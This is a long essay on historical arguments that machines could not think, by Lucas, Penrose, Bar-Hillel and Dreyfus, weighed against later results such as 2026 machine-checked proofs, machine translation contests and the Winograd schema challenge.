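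Lucas thought that a self-correcting machine would still fall under the theorem, since it would revise its beliefs by definite rules. However, as one of his footnotes implies, Gödel's proof applies to collections of statements that a machine can list one after another without ever retracting one. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each studied machines that may change their answers. Such a machine can settle in the long run on a collection that no machine could list without retractions. In general, nobody can tell at a given moment which of the machine's answers are final, and much the same is true of human mathematicians' answers.

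Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. He favoured the first possibility but did not think his theorem established it. He also accepted that some machine might match human mathematical ability, though people could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

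### Penrose's versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) Penrose applied the argument to the whole community of mathematicians. He reasoned that because mathematicians can convince one another by proofs, any algorithm behind their judgements must be one they share. They could then construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, although the algorithm could not establish it. He concluded that mathematicians do not judge truth by an algorithm, and he suspected that their understanding depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. But like Lucas's version, this one does not rule out that mathematicians use an algorithm they cannot identify or cannot know to be sound.

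Penrose tried to close the gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He supposed that a mathematician's methods are exactly those of some system *F*, and let *F*′ contain everything that *F* can derive with this supposition as an extra premise. The mathematician is certain that her methods are sound. If she is *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′. It follows that *G*(*F*′) is true but, as Penrose wrote, "it would not be a consequence of F'" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). Yet she derived *G*(*F*′) from the supposition that she is *F*, so it should be a consequence of *F*′. Penrose concluded that the supposition is false and that she is not *F*, whatever *F* may be.

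She no longer has to inspect *F* and judge it consistent, but she must be certain that her own methods are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this certainty alone produces the contradiction. Gödel's second theorem shows that a formal system with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency, and a reasoner who treats her own soundness as established gets into similar trouble whether or not she is a machine. She can avoid the contradiction by giving up her certainty that her methods are sound.

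Penrose replied that individual mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can recognise and correct them, and that he was concerned with conclusions that survive all correction. Frege's axioms show how hard it is for mathematicians themselves to tell which conclusions those are. The argument therefore fails in all its versions, though its conclusion may still be true.

### Machine proofs in November 2026

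Critics could have made all of these objections without seeing a computer. The mathematics that machines have done since then is a different kind of evidence.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Experts guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

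Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Lean is a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a small program, the kernel, to check. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves that statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's separate check, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

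Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that formal proof relies on set theory. People normally deal with Gödel's second theorem in this way. They use a system they already trust to prove that another is sound, rather than intuiting its soundness, and a machine can check that proof too.

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the entries in a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with *n* rows, both are sums of the same products and differ only in the signs. Mathematicians have a quick method for calculating the determinant, in which the number of additions and multiplications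 grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent.

In the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives Anthropic's bound: computing the permanent takes at least about 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) operations, where *c* is a constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *nᵏ*, because *nᵏ* equals 2 to the power *k* log *n* (with logarithms to base 2), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* however large *k* is. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Fortnow explains that the result does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary computation may be more powerful than additions and multiplications alone.

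Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with a diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". So machines have settled an open problem with the kind of reasoning that Lucas thought showed the mind was superior to machines.

Even so, none of this answers Lucas's argument. He had already accepted that a machine could carry out Gödel's procedure, and he wrote that machines could produce many truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can". His argument concerns a single sentence for each machine, which the machine's own system cannot prove, so it sets no limit on ordinary theorem proving. Any theorem proved in Lean is by definition provable in Lean's system, so it cannot be an example of what Lucas thought impossible, however deep it is.

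If someone built a device complex enough to handle its own Gödel sentence correctly, Lucas would say that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act" and that its builders had created a mind. Under that definition, no device could prove him wrong. He does not rule out creating an artificial mind, but he would not count such a mind as a machine.

Recent machine proofs count more against Penrose than against Lucas. Penrose believed that mathematical understanding in general, not just the judging of Gödel sentences, involves a process no computer can simulate. If so, one would expect a digital computer to contribute little to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The Riemann proof is imperfect evidence against that expectation because of Alpöge's guidance, but the unit distance proof, which a model produced in one attempt,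 is also evidence against it. Machines have now clearly proved important theorems, though the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast in 1957 that they would do so within ten years.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

When the Riemann proof appeared, nobody could explain it. McBurnett also quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge had said there was no paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000.

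The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such a proof does not serve a proof's purpose. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it themselves. To do that, they have to be able to understand and share it. Through most of history, proving a new theorem also meant grasping the ideas that make it true. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the ideal, but think the flood of machine-made ones may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal".

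Whether this changes the standard after the fact depends on what mathematicians accepted before. About a century ago, Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that this quickly became the accepted definition, although he knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written that way. Alpöge's code meets the definition better than almost any published paper.

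Mathematicians have also accepted computer proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand configurations in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. In 1998 Thomas Hales used a computer to prove Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that twelve referees spent four years on Hales's proof and reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the calculations. A leading journal published it in 2005.

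Duede took a more generous view in 2024, when he and Kevin Davey argued in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that an opaque AI system can give people a priori mathematical knowledge if a transparent proof checker examines its output, even when no human can survey the proof. The Riemann case closely fits this description. The two positions are compatible only if people can know a theorem from a proof that gives them no insight into it. In that case, the new objection is about insight, not about whether the theorem is established.

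The wish for insight is not new. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Months before the Riemann announcement, Weatherall and Wolfson argued in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for AI in mathematics from June 2026, gives proof two purposes, "certainty and understanding".

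De Toffoli and Duede state an old view of what proofs are good for. They raise the standard only if they refuse to call something a proof unless it is understood, since mathematicians did not apply that condition strictly to one another. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated results in his field and trusted the authors and other readers. As a student he once checked every step of a proof, but when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". There is still a real difference, because the mathematicians who proved those results could explain them. Appel, Haken and Hales also understood the strategy of their proofs, if not every case.

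A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also became public. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole proof depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

The complaint about Alpöge's proof may also be temporary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version that runs to about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Rubinstein has been using AI systems to write a guide in the style of traditional number theory. His 265-page draft of 22 November still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements and relies partly on the Lean code. Terence Tao expects mathematicians to put more of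 their effort into explaining proofs and finding better ones, and he calls AI's record at explaining them "decidedly mixed" so far.

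## Bar-Hillel in 1960: translation needs knowledge of the world

In 1960, a year before Lucas, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel based his objection on a six-word sentence that he thought no machine could translate. According to *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024), he was probably the only person working full-time in the field in June 1952. By 1958, about 250 people were.

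Many machine translation researchers were aiming for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human translator's. Bar-Hillel thought this aim was delaying useful work, because sponsors who expected a perfect machine would not accept one that did part of the job. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called the goal "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future".

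### The box and the pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy named little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Hardly any other language has one word for both, so a translator must choose. Anyone who knows English well chooses the playpen without noticing. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer" to make that choice, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

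Bar-Hillel argued that readers choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Translation programs used dictionaries that listed the meanings of "pen" but not the sizes of the objects.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that one could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words are enough only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Neighbouring words can also mislead. A program that chooses the French *plume* for "pen" whenever an inkstand is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

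His colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and that this was "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all in memory, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer them as people do.

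### Knowledge that someone has to write down

The infinite number of facts is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a program with a single rule for comparing numbers can work out any of the facts about the chairs on demand. Bar-Hillel partly conceded this when he wrote that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences. But he had no method that would work for everything people know. That was a good reason to expect no such machine soon, but a poor reason to say that nobody could imagine one.

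Bar-Hillel also assumed that people would have to write the knowledge into the machine, along with a scheme for drawing inferences from it. The task looks hopeless if someone has to record the size of every object and then think of every other kind of fact a sentence might depend on. But Turing had already proposed a machine that would learn from experience, and Samuel had published the results of his checkers program in 1959. Although neither had a method for learning about boxes and playpens, a program that learned from examples was imaginable in 1960. Hubert Dreyfus, who began using Bar-Hillel's argument in 1965, extended it into a case against rules.

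Bar-Hillel's warning about partial success does not depend on this assumption. He imagined a Russian sentence of twenty words with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, renderings remain. He argued that the last fifth of the job would still take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He used the term "80% fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such progress that the work is nearly done.

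### Masterman's reply from Cambridge

Bar-Hillel had first made the argument in a February 1959 report for the US Office of Naval Research. Margaret Masterman answered it that May for the Cambridge Language Research Unit. Her group wanted to translate with a thesaurus, which sorts words by subject. A program could then choose between a word's meanings by checking which subjects it shared with the words around it.

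In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) objected that nobody says things like "The box was in the pen". She called it a trick sentence, made by reversing the ordinary "The pen is in the box", and maintained that English speakers who heard it did not understand it. She thought a fair counterexample should come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and that people should be able to translate it.

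Masterman then supplied a context herself. In her story, a psychiatrist tells an audience of parents about John, a three-year-old who keeps putting his toy box under his mother's feet. His mother drops the box into his "play-pen", and Bar-Hillel's sentences follow almost word for word. John learns that things go in the pen, so he adds a lamp, an inkstand, the living-room cushions and his mother's apron, and covers everything in ink. Masterman's program would list the most common words and phrases in the passage, find "in the pen" among them, and give that phrase the same meaning throughout, so if it got the phrase right the first time, it would get it right every time.

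This does not answer Bar-Hillel's example, because her story reveals the meaning of "pen" by using "play-pen", a word that does not appear in his paragraph. She also suggested that a thesaurus entry for "in" could handle the original sentence. A rule that whatever follows "in" must be an enclosure would correctly choose the playpen there, but it would also wrongly choose the playpen in "The ink was in the pen".

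Masterman's demand for real texts was fairer. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument needed only a few, because a system that sometimes fails on them needs a person to check its output. Masterman's view of language has lasted better than her program. Following Wittgenstein, she thought that we should study a word through the contexts in which people use it, and she advised turning the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". Centrone and colleagues see the same idea of meaning as use in the systems that later learned to translate from large collections of text.

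### ALPAC and the human editor

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to look into the field. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation strictly, as producing a useful translation from source text without any human translating or editing. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee found there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was "in immediate prospect".

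This agreed with Bar-Hillel about the state of the art, though it had no bearing on what programs might someday do. Nelson could name only a few American institutions with projects still running, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic points out in its history of the report that people sometimes exaggerate the report's effect, since American research did not stop completely.

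Bar-Hillel had recommended that a machine produce a draft and a human post-editor correct it, for meaning as well as style. ALPAC also saw post-editing as the alternative to full automation, but could not say how much it would cost. For decades, anyone who needed a reliable translation from a machine had to follow some version of this advice. In *Machine Translation*, Locke (1975) still judged that computers "cannot predict meaning".

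### Translation learned from examples

Around 1990 researchers at IBM tried a different approach. Instead of writing rules, they let a program estimate probabilities from large collections of texts that existed in two languages. Given a source sentence *S*, the program looks for the translation *T* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*T*) × P(*S* | *T*)

The first factor is the probability of *T* as a sentence in the target language, which favours fluent output. The second is the probability of *S* given *T*, which favours accurate output.

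Centrone and colleagues illustrate the difference with "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program that takes one sentence at a time may read "duck" as the bird and write *Il a vu son canard*. In their illustration, a statistical program gives the verb reading a probability of 0.9 because "football" is close by. Weaver's method of looking at neighbouring words could therefore resolve more ambiguities than Bar-Hillel had allowed, once a program had enough text to count those words in.

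Large companies began to replace these systems with neural networks around 2015. The network turns the source text into lists of numbers and produces the translation piece by piece. A mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the source counts towards the next piece. Large language models learn from ordinary text as well as from translations. That text often describes people putting toys in boxes, boxes in rooms and ink in pens, so a model must learn a good deal about which things fit inside others to predict it well. Nobody has to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia for the machine, because existing text already contains most of that knowledge.

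Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a good test of such a model, because the model's training text probably includes discussions of it that give the answer. Even a program with no previous exposure to the sentence might choose the right meaning of "pen" without any information about size, because the word "toy" appears two sentences earlier, and toys are mentioned near playpens more often than near writing pens.

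### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to rule out shortcuts of this kind. The test, called the Winograd schema challenge, is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and first used such an example in 1972. Levesque's best-known item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. A twin sentence replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. As with the box and the pen, the reader has to know how size affects what fits inside what.

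The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun, or ignores the word that changes, will be right only half the time. Schemas are also supposed to be unsolvable by counting which words appear together. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

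At the first contest, in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1% as the first better-than-chance score, in 2018. Large language models trained further on similar problems reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People should score close to 100%.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) review this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Although Davis wrote most of the original schemas, they conclude that solving them is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". It is hard to check whether a schema obeys the rule that word counts cannot solve it, because the result depends on which texts are counted. The task was also narrow enough for researchers to build systems specially for it.

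The scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the prize would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. He raised this objection long before any program succeeded, so it does not look like another case of the AI effect. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

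The result is better evidence against Bar-Hillel's claim than for common sense in machines. He denied that a computer could have general common sense, and he also said that no program could pick a meaning that depends on such knowledge, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. A program that gets nine in ten varied examples right does much better than that, even if it relies partly on word patterns. Whether it understands the sentences is a separate question, which Searle raised in 1980.

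### How well machines translate now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest on texts that are new to the systems. In 2025 the organisers chose passages for their difficulty wherever they had enough material. For most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025). Scores can be compared only within a row.

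| From English into | Human translation | Best machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Simplified Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

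Human translations were available for fifteen language pairs and reached the top group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in ten. The human translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that their work was not checked as a legal or published translation would be. The annotators may also have had their own stylistic preferences, and in some languages they did not agree much with one another.

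Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Stories got the highest scores, but this is less impressive than it seems, because the organisers had too few stories to select the difficult ones and counting errors can miss a lifeless style. Systems also had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

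Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations "largely unusable". Systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, and they tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic. But the human translation into Maasai also scored below 10, and the annotators barely agreed in their scores, so this part of the evaluation may be unreliable too.

According to *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the company Cohere, the best systems had mostly "solved" an older WMT test set, and the new one was significantly harder. Ten of the new language pairs had no human translation to compare with. For these, as described in *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate the documents and automatically selected one version of each. They then had GPT-5.5 correct it where needed, a job Bar-Hillel had reserved for a person. Human judges later rated the results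 level with the strongest competing systems when the selected version came from a leading model, and up to 17 points lower when it did not. These ratings compare machines only with other machines.

Human editors may still improve on machine translations. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank the entries in each language. Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second wherever they were entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The model may rank wording that stays close to the original too highly, and Kim and colleagues leave that question to human judges.

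### How much of the objection survives

Bar-Hillel's objection has been partly vindicated. He was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, which the dictionaries and hand-written rules of his day did not supply. His practical advice was also sound, because fully automatic translation at a professional level stayed out of reach for more than half a century, about as far ahead as "the foreseeable future" can reasonably mean.

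Bar-Hillel was wrong about every "imaginable" program because he considered only programs whose knowledge people had written in. The failures that remain also fit his account badly. He was sure that sentences like his existed in every language, so his obstacle should hold machines back in all of them. But the same model can beat a professional in Czech and fall ten points short in Icelandic, which has far less text to learn from. Japanese is an exception to this pattern, since the human translator still came out ahead despite the plentiful Japanese text.

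## Dreyfus from 1965: intelligence cannot be reduced to rules

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He had prepared the address with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four forecasts for the next ten years:

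1. A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

None of these forecasts had come true by November 1967. According to AGIRecord, an online record of AI forecasts, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. The forecast about psychology has still not come true. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998),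 Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. But each forecast had a deadline, and chess took four times as long as he had allowed.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began with the forecasts. He taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell also worked. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found early success on easy tasks, then large promises, then unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start. He thought researchers persisted because they assumed that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps like those of a digital computer, so that a failing program only needs better steps. Dreyfus compared the researchers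 to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus believed that people avoid these difficulties because they have three abilities that digital programs lack: fringe consciousness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity.

Fringe consciousness is the use of information that a person is not attending to. Dreyfus's main example is a chess player whose spoken thoughts Simon had published. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus asked how he had noticed the rook. By Newell and Simon's own estimate, a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so he can hardly have checked every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus concluded that background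 cues from all over the board had made one area look promising. He called this "zeroing in", and contrasted it with "counting out" moves and replies. He also asked why the player, if he had been counting out unconsciously, quickly and well, would switch to doing it slowly and consciously once he had spotted the rook.

The ability to tell the essential from the accidental matters most in solving problems. Newell and Simon compared what people said as they worked through logic exercises with the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that reduced the distance between a starting point and a goal. One person realised that his next step would undo an earlier one, so he went back and corrected the earlier step. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. When the researchers later added planning, they first sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential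 ones. Dreyfus objected that this sorting was the part that needed insight, and that they had done it themselves before the program started.

Tolerance of ambiguity is the ability to make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" may mean pressing up against the speaker when said to a child in a crowd, or staying a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus thought a computer would need an exact meaning for every word before it could fix the meaning of any, because each word's meaning depends on the others. He saw the same circularity in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger.

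Dreyfus used a horse-racing example to argue that faster computers would not help. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, and Dreyfus admitted that a program restricted to such facts might beat the average handicapper. But the result might also depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Like Bar-Hillel, he thought the possibly relevant facts were endless, so a program that checked them all would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

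Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the same is true of people, since anyone who is not superhumanly well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. The example therefore proves only that a machine cannot be perfect. From the 1980s, the gambler Bill Benter made large profits betting on horse races in Hong Kong with a statistical model of each horse's chances. He improved its estimates by combining them with the public betting odds, which reflect some of what other bettors know about allergies and quarrels. Dreyfus was right that such facts matter, but a program could use them without anyone listing them.

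### Turing and the informality of behaviour

Dreyfus's case is a detailed form of the eighth objection on Turing's list, that no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. Turing's example was a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, and then meets a faulty signal showing both. He agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People could lack complete rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour, and a machine needs only the latter. Behaviour can also look lawless from outside when it follows a fixed program. Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

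Dreyfus accepted much of this. He had no doubt that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and he agreed that a digital computer with enough memory and time could calculate what the brain does. But he answered that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He objected that digital computers had no practical way to achieve intelligence, because rules of conduct are incomplete and the laws of the brain are too complicated, but he did not believe that intelligence was beyond science.

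### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus was more specific than most philosophical critics. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and listed the kind of program that suited each. The table here is a shortened version of his table, with an added column of later results.

| Area | Some of his examples | Kind of program | What machines did later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Already possible in 1965 |
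| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | None | Distorted text, 2014; five-minute Turing test, 2025 |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics | Algorithm, or a limit on the growth of the search | Checkers title, 1994; checkers solved, 2007 |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Search-pruning heuristics | Chess, 1997; go, 2016; Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |

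Dreyfus expected digital computers to do well in areas I and III, make only a little progress in area IV, and fail in area II.

Checkers went as he expected. The program Chinook took the world title against human players in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. In 2007 its developers proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But Dreyfus's reason for separating checkers from chess was poor. He wrote that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that simple arithmetic rules this out. If a player has five legal moves on average, twenty moves can be played in 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move.

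Machines have gone much further in chess, go and mathematics than his table allowed. Search was enough to beat the world champion at chess, but not at go. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that people had failed to answer since the 1930s. The mathematical results machines produced in 2026 are far deeper.

The entry "None" for non-formal activities is the boldest in the table, so it is the most useful to test. Distorted patterns are a fair example, because websites once asked visitors to read warped letters to tell people from programs. By 2014 a Google neural network could read the hardest of these with 99.8% accuracy. In language, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and machine translations have since matched or beaten professional ones in several languages. "None" is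 false as a claim about all digital programs, but it has held up well for programs whose rules people write by hand, because no such program has done these things as well as people do.

### Papert's reply and the game of 1967

Papert's reply is an angry draft subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". It is still useful because Papert noticed that Dreyfus was making three different claims: that there is a limit in principle to what digital computers can do, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs had already achieved.

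Papert replied to the claim that computers are limited in principle by saying that talk of people's "infinite" abilities was either false or trivial. Computers do have limits, but some, such as being unable to draw a round square, apply to people too. A limit also matters to research only if someone can say where it is. He thought that Dreyfus kept mistaking his own failure to imagine a program for proof that none could exist. The supposed circle of meanings is an example. In the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Programmers also routinely define a quantity in terms of itself. The factorial of *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the calculation stops because the factorial of 0 is defined as 1.

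Dreyfus had also used a well-known illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. A computer scanning the lines point by point, he wrote, would register them as equal. Papert replied that some real programs erred in the same direction as people, because a program has to process the space around a line to recognise it as a line. These replies defeat Dreyfus's arguments for a limit in principle, but they do not show that a program could handle ordinary language, and Papert did not claim that they did.

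The claim about stagnation was partly right. Dreyfus took most of his evidence from a 1963 anthology of early papers, and Papert complained that he mistook a shift towards specialised technical problems for a lack of progress. One of Dreyfus's examples was a 1963 judgement that no versatile machine for reading print was in sight, yet by 1968, according to Papert, customers could choose between several dozen kinds. But Dreyfus was right about translation, as ALPAC's report confirmed in 1966.

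Dreyfus's claim that AI was near its limit held up worst. He had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and described how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything.

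This is a fair defence of that one sentence. But Dreyfus had also written that significant progress on such games would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and Mac Hack ran on a digital one. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was significant progress, the method behind Dreyfus's prediction was unreliable. If it was not, Papert argued, Dreyfus now meant by "significant" something close to the best human play, and the researchers he had called deluded were hoping for much less than that.

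The game proves little about chess, since Mac Hack played only once against a weak opponent. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and a chess coach who published *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* thinks he was a beginner. But the game does show that it was unsafe to infer a permanent limit from the programs of 1965. Papert suspected that many of them had played badly because of bugs. He thought that a lack of theory, money and skilled people was holding the field back, and he turned out to be right, though he badly underestimated the resources needed. His example of an expensive requirement was a memory of a billion bits, which could not hold even a small language model of today.

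### Lighthill and the explosion of search

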